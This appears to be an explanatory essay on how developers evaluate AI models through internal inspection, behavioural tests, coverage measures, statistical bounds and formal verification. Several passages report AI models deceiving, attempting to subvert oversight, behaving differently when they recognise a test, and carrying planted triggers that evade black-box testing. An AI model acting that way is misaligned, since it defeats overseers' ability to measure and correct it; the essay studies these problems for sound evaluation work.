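# How model developers check AI models: inspecting activations and testing inputs and outputs

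## What a model developer needs an explanation for

An explanation of a machine-learning model is information about why the model produces the outputs it does. Developers get this information mainly by inspecting the numbers the model computes between input and output, and by feeding it chosen inputs and studying how the outputs change.

Developers need both because of how they make neural networks, the type of model behind current image classifiers and chatbots. A training program, not a person, produces the rules a network follows, by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Training doesn't produce a description of what each part of the network does. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with an aeroplane, whose wings and wheels were put there by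 engineers to do specific jobs. Knowing what the parts do makes it easier to check that the whole aeroplane is safe.

### From input to output

A network works on lists of numbers. A photograph enters as the brightness values of its pixels. Each unit, or neuron, in the first layer multiplies those values by fixed numbers called weights, adds the products, and applies a simple rule to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. A very common rule changes negative sums to zero. Under this rule, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and inputs 3 and 4 has the activation 2×3 − 1×4 = 2. With inputs 1 and 4, the sum would be −2 and the activation 0.

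The second layer takes the first layer's activations as its inputs, and so on to the last. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, write the whole chain as

f(x) = SoftMax(g_L(g_{L−1}(… g_2(g_1(x)))))

where x is the input, each g is a layer and L is the number of layers. The last layer produces the output scores, also called logits, one for each possible answer. SoftMax turns them into probabilities: it raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

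The network computes new activations for each input, but only training changes its weights. The training program computes a gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The final weights determine how the network turns inputs into outputs, a procedure called the learned computation. A developer can print every weight and activation and still not know why the network classified a mole as malignant.

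Language models add a few parts to this scheme. The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer keeps one running list of numbers at each token position, the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds its own result to it:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + what the layer computed

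Each layer has a part called attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and another part that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list of numbers at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. A 500-word reply takes more than 500 steps, and each step produces new activations at every layer.

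### The model boundary

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its activations, gradients or weights.

The terms "black-box" and "white-box" come from security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines them by what an auditor can do. With black-box access, the auditor designs inputs and analyses the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor read weights, activations and gradients, and train the model further. The term "grey-box" is best avoided because its meaning varies between papers. Casper and colleagues use it for any access in between, such as seeing some activations or the probabilities behind the chosen words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for an investigator, typically a company running someone else's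 model, who has the logs, prompts and records of tool use but cannot see the model's internals.

Developers own their models, so permission rarely limits their choice between black-box and white-box methods. Black-box tests work on any model, however its makers built it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that, in audits, their results are also faithful to how the system would behave in practice. But a model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues add that black-box testers cannot study one component, such as a filter that screens the model's outputs, separately from the rest. White-box methods can examine individual components, but they produce numbers that somebody has to interpret.

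### Why developers ask

Builders of expert systems, the programs of the 1970s and 1980s that reasoned with hand-written rules, wanted explanations both to test the system and to win its users' trust. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) argue in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that these two purposes still divide the people who ask for explanations. In their view, developers mainly want explanations for quality assurance, to help them test, debug and evaluate a system and make it more robust. Users want to know whether to trust an output and act on it, or how to justify having acted. The paper adds two more communities, theorists who study how networks function and "ethicists" concerned with fairness and accountability, and notes that one person can belong to several.

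*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018), another paper by the same five researchers, sorts people by role: creators, operators, executors (who make decisions using the output), decision-subjects, data-subjects (whose data went into training) and examiners. Creators want to improve performance, which may mean higher accuracy, less computation, greater safety or less bias. When a bank uses a model to assess loan applicants, an applicant wants to know how to get a better risk score, but the bank may worry that applicants who understand the model well will game it. The bank might therefore never show customers an explanation that helps the developer find a fault.

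In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, Ward writes that developers also need to predict when a model will misbehave so that they can correct it. For this they mostly need global explanations, which describe the model as a whole, while end users need local explanations, which account for a single output.

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who had no explanation tools, and most of these struggled to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs. The other thirty or so described how their organisations used explanations. Engineers and data scientists were the main users, and they used explanations to check models before release. Few organisations showed any to end users. These findings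 fit Preece and colleagues' account, but practice differed in that every technique in use was local rather than global. The most common was feature importance, a form of attribution that scores each part of an input by how much the output depended on it.

One company in the study ran into this limitation. It built detectors of facial expressions from video of drivers, and its engineers looked at heatmaps, which shade the regions of a picture with high attribution. A few heatmaps were enough to expose a fault in a detector of raised cheeks, which depended on the mouth because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers also wanted to understand the model's behavior across 100 million frames, but each heatmap explains only one frame, and an average of pixel scores over different scenes is meaningless.

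These interviews predate the spread of large language models. Most of the organisations with deployed explanations also belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they were probably keener on explanations than the rest of the industry. A more recent study found even less use. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) conducted 15 interviews with engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, and no organisation explicitly reported using explainability algorithms. Debugging was mostly manual. Engineers picked a few users and checked what the recommender gave them, or compared a user with others who had similar habits. One interviewee didn't know which attribution methods colleagues used for debugging, but thought they "probably use everything". News recommenders differ greatly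 from frontier language models, and some of these teams were small. Still, the engineers had the need that Preece and colleagues describe, and they met it mostly with manual checks. We can't learn from interviews like these whether explanations would have helped them find more faults. Researchers study that question by planting known faults in models.

### Verification and validation

Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the system does what its users need. A payroll program that computes overtime exactly as specified passes verification, but it fails validation if the specification has the wrong overtime rule.

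Preece and colleagues connect verification and validation with two types of explanation. They link verification to what they call transparent methods, which draw on a model's inner states, because verification is concerned with how the system works inside. They link validation, which is more concerned with what the system does, to after-the-fact (post-hoc) methods, such as showing similar examples from the training data. This places developers and theorists with verification and transparent methods, and users and ethicists with validation and post-hoc methods.

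They offer this "at risk of overgeneralising", and the risk is real, because their own account of verification includes ordinary accuracy testing, in which a developer holds back part of the data and counts the model's errors on it. Such a test uses only inputs and outputs. The same researchers, writing as Tomsett and colleagues, say that creators need both kinds of information. The interviews by Bhatt and colleagues also suggest this. At financial institutions in their study, risk analysts reviewed attributions before launch to see whether a model relied on the features a person would use. The attributions came from an after-the-fact method, but the review was part of building the model.

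Evidence from inside a model can also be used for validation. Dreyer and colleagues searched a widely used image classifier for neurons that respond to watermarks and found some. Developers don't want an image classifier to rely on watermarks, so one who finds such neurons has reason to ask whether the classifier is the right system.

A deeper problem with "building the system right" is that verification compares a system with a specification, and a neural network usually has only a partial one. Its training data specify answers, at least for the examples they contain, but not the steps for reaching them. Preece and colleagues acknowledge that how to formally specify a deep network's intended behaviour is an open question. The network's inner workings usually have no specification at all, so a developer who reads the activations can compare them only with a general sense of what a sensible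 procedure would look like. The two purposes are still distinct, but each can no longer be paired with one type of method.

### Three questions and a ruler

It is useful to divide explanations by what the developer wants to know. One question is whether the model behaves correctly, meaning that it gives acceptable outputs on the inputs that matter. Another is what the model represents, meaning which properties of the input its activations carry. A third is what procedure it uses to compute its outputs. People easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. The textbook chapter *Explainability*, for example, warns that explaining how a model used its inputs does not explain why the model is right.

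For example, Rieger and colleagues report that their networks for detecting skin cancer in photographs learned to use rulers as a sign of cancer. Doctors often lay a ruler beside a lesion they believe is cancerous, to record its size. In a public collection of skin images, the researchers found a ruler or similar measure in about 13 per cent of the cancerous images and 5 per cent of the benign ones, though they described the count as very rough. At those rates, the presence of a ruler multiplies the odds of cancer by 2.6.

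An ordinary accuracy test may well miss the problem, because test photographs from the same source contain the same rulers. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on diagnosing skin conditions, cites an experiment by Bissoto and colleagues in which classifiers stayed accurate after the experimenters removed the lesion from the pictures.

A better test changes only the ruler. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, took images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas and digitally added scale bars from six sources. They gave all the versions to a classifier already approved for sale. Without a bar, it correctly cleared 87.9 per cent of the moles. With four of the six bars, the figure fell to between 43.9 per cent and zero, where the classifier called every harmless mole a melanoma. Its detection of melanomas did not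 change significantly. The test shows that the product is unreliable on images with certain scale bars, but not what the network represents. The other two bars caused no comparable drop, so the network may be responding to some pattern of lines or contrast that only certain bars have.

Suppose a developer looks inside such a network and finds a neuron that is active whenever a ruler is in view. The network represents rulers, but the developer still doesn't know whether or how it uses that information. It might add to the cancer score whenever the neuron is active, which would be a serious fault. It might use the ruler to judge the width of the lesion, which is one of the signs doctors use. Or no later layer might use the neuron. Dreyer and colleagues point out that a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, can detect that the network encodes a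 concept but cannot establish that the network uses it.

Rieger and colleagues illustrate their finding with heatmaps in which the ruler stands out as important. According to *CAMEO*, however, one common heatmap method responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges, so it keeps highlighting a ruler in the corner of the image. A bright ruler in a heatmap is therefore some evidence of a fault, but weaker than it looks.

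A developer can know the procedure a network follows without knowing how often it will make mistakes. Suppose a network calls a lesion cancerous when its score is above zero, and adds 2 to the score if the photograph contains a ruler. A benign mole that would otherwise score −3 is still called benign at −1, but one that would score −1 rises to 1 and becomes a false alarm. How often this happens depends on how many moles score just below zero and how many photographs contain rulers, and neither number is part of the procedure. Test results can also leave the procedure uncertain, because two networks can give the same answers on every test photograph even though one uses the ruler to measure lesions and the other treats it as a sign of cancer. If a clinic puts a ruler beside every mole, the first network could still give sound diagnoses, while the second could raise many false alarms.

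## Testing behaviour at the inputs and outputs

A behavioural test consists of one or more related inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. In Winkler and colleagues' experiment with scale bars, for example, the inputs are the same photograph with and without a bar, and a natural condition is that the classifier gives both versions the same diagnosis.

### The oracle problem

Testing a system's outputs requires a way to tell whether they are correct, which software engineers call a test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define it as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. The difficulty of making this distinction is called the oracle problem. For a payroll program, the oracle can be a second calculation, and for a skin-cancer classifier it can be a biopsy result. No such procedure exists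 for a chatbot's advice on a family quarrel. Barr and colleagues describe people as the last resort in such cases, because people know the unwritten expectations a system has to meet. However, human checking is slow and expensive.

An oracle can also be wrong. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. An unsound oracle accepts some incorrect behaviour, an error that *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls a miss. An incomplete oracle rejects some correct behaviour, which is a false alarm. Suppose a tester asks a language model for the capital of France. An oracle that accepts only the exact output "Paris" is sound but incomplete, because it rejects "The capital is Paris". An oracle that accepts any output containing "Paris" accepts that sentence, but it is unsound because it also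 accepts "Lyon, not Paris".

### Kinds of behavioural test

The most familiar behavioural test measures a model's accuracy on held-out data by comparing its outputs with the labels. Tobin explains in *Lecture 10*, part of a course on building machine-learning systems, that if the test data and the data the model receives in use come from the same distribution, the model's expected performance is the same on both. Even then, the average may hide poor results on rare kinds of input, and the score covers only the metric that the developer chose to measure.

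Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, showed that a model with a high average score can still fail often on particular kinds of input. They tested programs for sentiment analysis, which classify a text as positive, negative or neutral. Two research models correctly classified 91.5 and 93.9 per cent of the held-out sentences that contained a negation. On invented sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", they failed 74 and 30 per cent of the time.

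Their method, CheckList, asks testers to list the abilities a task needs, such as handling negation or names, and to test each one in three ways. A minimum-functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. Google's commercial sentiment program failed 76.4 per cent of a set modelled on "I didn't love the food". An invariance test changes something that should not affect the answer. When the researchers swapped one place name for another in tweets to airlines, Google's program changed its prediction for 20.8 per cent of them. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding a phrase like "You are lame" should never make a tweet's score more positive, but the score from Google's program rose noticeably in 34.6 per cent of cases.

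These programs date from 2019, so their failure rates are out of date. The study also measured whether the method helps testers, which matters more now. Eighteen people with experience of language processing each spent two hours testing a model. Those without guidance found an average of 2.2 bugs that they considered worth investigating, while those given CheckList's list of abilities and sentence templates found 6.2. A Microsoft team using CheckList also found many previously unknown bugs in a product it had already tested extensively.

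Invariance and directional tests don't require anyone to know the right answer to a single input. They belong to a family called metamorphic tests, which, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the condition as

R_i(x₁, …, x_n) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(x_n))

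where f is the model and the x's are inputs. Whenever the inputs stand in the relation R_i, the outputs must stand in the relation R_o. In one of their tests, R_i was "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and R_o was "the two answers are equal". They gave GPT-4 a description of a man and asked whether it followed that he was performing. GPT-4 answered that the description left this open. For a paraphrase of the same input, it answered that the conclusion did follow. At least one answer must be wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which.

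A single relation can check any number of inputs, so this kind of testing takes little effort. Cho and colleagues applied 36 relations to three language models in about 560,000 tests, and the models failed 18 per cent of them on average. They checked 937 of the failures by hand and found that only about 60 per cent were real faults. False alarms can occur because a relation may not hold for every input. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of replacing a word with a synonym, which should leave a text's sentiment unchanged. But changing "the furniture was inexpensive" to "the furniture was cheap" can turn praise into criticism, so a model that labels the two differently may be right both times. Metamorphic tests also miss faults, because a model that gives the same wrong answer to both versions passes.

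In all these tests, a person, a dataset or a template supplies the inputs. In adversarial search, a program looks for inputs on which the model fails. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, compare it to fuzzing, the practice of bombarding software with altered inputs until something breaks. One common method, projected gradient descent, starts from an input x with the correct label y and looks for a small change δ that will

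maximise L(h(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where h is the model, L measures its error and ε limits the size of the change, for example the largest change to any one pixel. The gradient indicates how to alter each pixel to increase the error. Tiny alterations can have a large effect because there are so many pixels. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction shifts the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. That may be enough to change the answer, though nobody looking at the picture would notice.

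This search needs gradients, so it is a white-box method. The resulting test is still an ordinary input with a condition on the output, so anyone can rerun it without access to the model's internals. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) also used gradients, but with a different oracle. It searched for inputs on which several networks built for the same job disagreed. One steering network correctly turned left when shown a photograph of a road, but turned right, into the guardrail, when shown a slightly darker version. However, networks that learned from similar data may share a fault and agree on the wrong answer, which this method would miss.

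In red teaming, testers try to provoke harmful outputs. A successful attempt proves that a failure exists but doesn't show how common it is, as *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Developers now use language models for much of the work of writing and grading tests. In October 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released an open-source tool called Petri. As Anthropic describes the process, a person supplies seed instructions for the tests, and an auditor model then converses with the model under test. The auditor can invent tools, simulate their results and rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scores each transcript. In an early run with 111 seed instructions and 14 frontier models, Anthropic found deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to subvert oversight. The company has used Petri on every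 Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 it handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

Petri explores many kinds of bad behaviour, while a related tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), tests for one that a researcher specifies. It generates scenarios that might bring out the behaviour and measures how often and how severely it occurs. Bloom's scores correlated strongly with the researchers' own judgements and separated ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones. This is better evidence for its ranking of models than for the rates it reports, because a judge model that missed half of every model's failures would still rank the models correctly. The rates also depend on the mix of scenarios, which may be very different from conversations in real use.

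### Neuron coverage

Testers also need some way to tell whether they have tested enough. Engineers who test ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. For neural networks this measure is useless, because the program performs the same multiplications and additions for every input. Pei and colleagues found that in most of their systems a single random input executed 100 per cent of the code but activated less than 10 per cent of the neurons. They proposed to count neurons instead:

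neuron coverage = neurons with an activation above t on at least one test input ÷ all neurons

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that the test inputs activate above a threshold t. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats it as the counterpart of counting executed statements in ordinary software. Coverage depends heavily on t. In a six-neuron example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, it falls from 67 per cent at a threshold of 0 to 17 per cent at 0.75.

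Neuron coverage combines the two approaches by using activations to judge a set of behavioural tests, but it doesn't seem to work. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) altered two adversarial search methods so that they also raised coverage, and generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks. If coverage measured thoroughness, test sets with higher coverage should have exposed more faults. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with fault detection in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative one in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The study counted a fault whenever a small change to an input misled the network, so its evidence concerns that type of fault. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-driven search with plain gradient-based search. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage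 Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the coverage-driven method was less effective.

These results leave open why DeepXplore found so many faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes the earlier successes of high-coverage testing to the adversarial search that accompanied it. An example from Pei and colleagues suggests what is wrong with the measure. They imagine a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars, with one neuron for noses and another for red, and that mistakes a clown's red nose for a car. A test set with an ordinary face and a red car activates both neurons and gets full credit for them, even though it doesn't include a clown. A buggy line of code can't cause trouble until it runs, but a fault in a network may lie in a combination of activations that are harmless separately.

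Later measures are designed to capture combinations of activations, but they also have problems. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, examined a leading measure based on how widely activations vary and how they vary together. If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with activations of +5 and −5 lower it to 62.5, so the extra tests reduce coverage. The measure's designers had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but coverage then depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues found that order alone changed it by up to 10.42 per cent.

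### From "it passed" to "it works"

If a model passes 1,000 tests, a developer who concludes that it will rarely fail in use is assuming that the tests resemble the inputs it will receive, that the oracle scored its outputs correctly, and that it behaves the same way in tests as in use. Even if all three assumptions hold, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds.

If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

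(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 1,000 passes, the bound is 0.00299, or about 0.3 per cent. A failure rate that high would mean about 30,000 failures in ten million uses. The bound is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the tests, so the true rate may be far lower. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the number of tests needed to detect a fault that occurs at a known rate. If a fault appears in one test in 1,000, a tester needs 2,996 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and 4,606 for a 99 per cent chance.

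The bound assumes that the tests are independent. People using CheckList's templates produced about 200 sentences per test. If a model handles either all the sentences from a template correctly or none of them, 1,000 sentences from five templates count as only five independent tests, and the bound is 45 per cent.

Testers can sometimes get by with fewer queries if they choose their inputs well. Hartmann and colleagues wanted to measure how much worse a classifier of hateful comments performed for some social groups than for others. Their method trains two small models that match the classifier's answers so far, one making the gap between groups as large as possible and the other making it as small as possible. It then queries the classifier on the comments where the two models disagree most. In one experiment, the method estimated the gap to within 0.02 after 144 queries, while ordinary sampling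 balanced across groups took 5,956. This works for an average difference that shows up in many answers. It is unlikely to help nearly as much with a failure that occurs once in a million inputs, because the small models have no example to learn from until the first failure appears.

#### Do the tests resemble use?

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details such as the starting weights. The 50 classifiers averaged 75.9 per cent on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's standard score gave little indication of how well it would perform on damaged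 pictures. Even on the standard test, pairs of classifiers gave different answers to an average of 16 per cent of the pictures, though their scores were nearly equal.

The researchers call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ elsewhere. They found the same pattern in networks that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten networks that differed only in their random seed varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. There were only 287 such pictures, but the difference was larger than chance would readily explain. A hospital with that camera could receive a better or a worse network and be unable to tell which from the held-out score.

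D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check specific requirements, such as good performance on a new camera. These help if the developer thinks of the right requirement. Srivastava calculates what happens if nobody does. Suppose a model fails on some type of input that makes up a share ε of the test data but a larger share δ of the inputs in use. After m random tests, any method of estimating the failure rate in use has an average error of at least

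(δL / 4)(1 − ε)^m

for either the faulty model or a sound model that behaves identically on all other inputs. Here L is the difference in average loss between the two types of input. Take a self-driving car that always fails in snow and otherwise never does, so that L is 1. If one test picture in 10,000 contains snow but half of a customer's trips do, then after 1,000 tests the average error is at least 0.11. The reason is simple. About 90 per cent of the time, a random set of 1,000 pictures contains no snow at all, and a good car and a bad one produce identical results.

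A tester who suspects that snow causes failures can test in snow. But Srivastava also proves that even testers who choose their inputs freely can miss some models' faults. These models fail only on inputs that contain the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that nobody can work out without a secret key. No black-box test is therefore sufficient for every possible model. This result is a serious concern if somebody may have planted such a trigger on purpose, but it is much weaker evidence about faults that arise in ordinary training.

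Srivastava's paper also proposes white-box methods as a solution, but this part is less convincing because the access to real use that it assumes would solve the problem without a probe. The theorem assumes a probe that detects from a model's internals, with known accuracy, when the dangerous condition is present. It also assumes that the tester has samples from real use and can score the model's outputs on them. If the probe is right 90 per cent of the time, both when the condition is present and when it is absent, the formula requires about 62,000 such samples to estimate the failure rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. But the tester could average the scores without using the probe, and by the same inequality that Srivastava uses, about 740 samples would then be enough.

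#### Did the oracle score the tests correctly?

Even popular benchmarks contain wrong answers. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. If 3 per cent of a test's labels are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97 per cent, and a model that scores 99 per cent must have matched some of the wrong labels.

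A careful reader can find traces of wrong labels, but when an oracle misses failures the record looks clean, which is more dangerous. If a judge model catches only a share s of the failures, the bound on the failure rate after n passes rises from 3/n to about 3/(sn). With a judge that catches 60 per cent, the bound for ten million uses rises from 30,000 failures to 50,000. This calculation assumes that the judge misses failures at random. If it can't recognise one type of failure, such as a subtle error in a medical calculation, no number of passes can bound the rate of that type. Developers can estimate s by having people grade a sample of the transcripts, but people may overlook the same subtle errors.

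#### Does the model behave in tests as it does in use?

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and fully turned on the pollution controls only during the test. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they didn't show what the cars emitted on the road.

Language models can also pick up signs that they are in a test, such as an artificial story or a company with an implausible name, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, and people would about 92 per cent of the time. *Petri 2.0* warns that capable models can change their behaviour when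 they recognise a test, so the results may overestimate their safety.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and it recognises 900 tests out of 1,000. Only the other 100 give any information about real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3 to 3 per cent, or about 300,000 failures in ten million uses. Running more tests of the same kind is inefficient, because nine in ten are wasted and the tester usually doesn't know which ones.

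Testers therefore try to make their tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against evaluation awareness, including a classifier that flags implausible behaviour by the auditor model. Researchers also look for signs of evaluation awareness in activations. Spotting small inconsistencies is useful in many other jobs, so models may get better at it, and each new generation may need more realistic tests. Evaluation awareness seems to me the hardest objection to behavioural tests to answer from outputs alone, because a model that conceals a fault and a model without the fault can produce the same transcripts.

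### What formal verification adds

Formal verification proves a claim about every input in a region instead of testing a sample. The simplest method carries ranges of values through the network. The neuron from the earlier example has weights 2 and −1 and inputs 3 and 4. If each input can vary by up to 0.1, the weighted sum is at least 2×2.9 − 4.1 = 1.7 and at most 2×3.1 − 3.9 = 2.3, so the activation lies between 1.7 and 2.3 for every input in the region. The program passes this range to the next layer and continues to the outputs. If the lowest possible score for "harmless" is still above the highest possible score for "cancerous", changing each input by up to 0.1 cannot alter the diagnosis.

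This method settles in one step a question that adversarial search can't, because a search can miss inputs that cause failures. However, the ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose the next layer subtracts one copy of this neuron's activation from another. The true result is always 0, but the method uses only the two ranges, each from 1.7 to 2.3, so it gives a range of −0.6 to 0.6 for the difference. After many layers, the ranges may be too wide to prove anything, even about a sound network.

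Exact methods avoid this by treating the cases where each neuron is active or zero separately. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) used one to prove safety properties of networks for a drone collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 such neurons, allowing up to 2^300 combinations of cases, most of which the method rules out early. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method can become impractically slow as networks grow.

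Proofs are also limited to properties that can be stated mathematically. "The diagnosis stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.01" can be stated this way, but "the network recognises melanomas" can't, because nobody has a formula that picks out the photographs of melanomas. The proof for a photograph therefore guarantees that the diagnosis is stable, but not that it is correct. For a chatbot, the corresponding property would be something like "never gives dangerous advice", which has no mathematical definition either. This makes the oracle problem stricter for proofs than for testing, where a human judge can decide individual cases without a definition.

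### The case for relying on tests

The best argument that tests can be enough comes from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that lithium's effect on mood is still not well understood. Doctors relied on evidence that the drugs helped patients. London argues that we should judge medical AI the same way, by carefully measuring its accuracy and reliability. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam similarly argue that current explanation methods can't show that a particular decision is right, and that thorough validation on real patients is a more direct way to establish that a system is safe.

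Medicine also shows that a plausible mechanism can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients who had them were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. A developer who finds a reassuring explanation inside a network could make the same mistake, and only a test would reveal it.

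I find this a convincing argument against accepting explanations in place of tests. But its case that tests are sufficient depends on features of drug trials that tests of AI models often lack. A trial gives the drug to real patients and counts outcomes that matter, such as deaths, whereas most tests of language models use invented situations and rely on a judge model's scores. London and Ghassemi and colleagues ask for the kind of evidence a trial provides, so their argument gives little support to a developer who has only run benchmarks.

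Drug trials are also subject to the 3/n bound. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, it may still affect one patient in 1,000, so regulators keep collecting reports after they approve a drug. Developers can also monitor models after release, and for a film recommender this is probably enough. Monitoring is much less reassuring for an AI agent that can delete a company's records or send its money abroad, because the first report may come after a loss that nobody can reverse.

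Every batch of a drug also contains the same molecule, which cannot detect that it is in a trial. Retraining a model produces a new one, so strictly speaking, the old test results apply only to the old model. D'Amour and colleagues' experiments show that using a different random seed in training can change how a model handles unfamiliar inputs.

Finally, drug researchers usually know something about how the body absorbs and breaks down a substance, and which organs it may harm, before they give it to patients. This helps them decide what to measure. Knowledge of a model's internals can likewise help developers choose what to test. For example, a developer who knows about the watermark neurons that Dreyer and colleagues found can test the same pictures with and without a watermark, which might never occur to anyone otherwise.

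## Explaining an output by its inputs and by the model's own account

A failed test shows a developer that an output is wrong, but not which part of the input led to it. If a bank's model turns down a loan applicant with a good record, the cause might be the applicant's income, age or postcode. Developers try to find the cause by scoring how much each part of the input influenced the output or, with a language model, by asking the model to explain its output.

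An attribution method takes a model and an input and returns a score for each part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a column of a table. The score can measure either sensitivity or share. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if that part changed slightly. Share is how much of the output that part accounts for, compared with a baseline such as a black image or an average applicant. Hegazy warns in *Deep Learning Interpretability* that people have long confused the two.

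Suppose a credit score rises steadily from 0 for an applicant with no savings to 1 for an applicant with €10,000, and then stays flat. For an applicant with €20,000, the score's sensitivity to savings is zero, because a small change in savings doesn't change the score. But savings account for this applicant's entire score of 1 if the baseline is an applicant with no savings. A developer worried about typing errors in the savings field needs the sensitivity, while a developer explaining why this applicant scored higher than someone without savings needs the share of the score that savings account for.

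### Five ways to calculate the scores

**Occlusion** removes one part of the input and measures how far the output falls. For a photograph of a mole, the developer covers a small square in grey, runs the classifier again, records the drop in the score for "cancerous", and moves the square along. The developer needs access only to the model's inputs and outputs. But a photograph with a grey square is unlike anything in the training data, so some of the drop may come from the square itself. Occlusion can also miss parts that duplicate each other. If a photograph contains two rulers, covering one may not change the score because the other is still visible.

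**LIME** makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original. It chooses the numbers w and b that

minimise Σ π(z) · (f(z) − b − w·z)²

where z runs over the copies and π(z) is larger for closer ones. In practice it also penalises large values of w. The entries of w are the scores. They depend on how far the copies stray from the original, and if the model curves sharply in that region, no weighted sum will fit it well.

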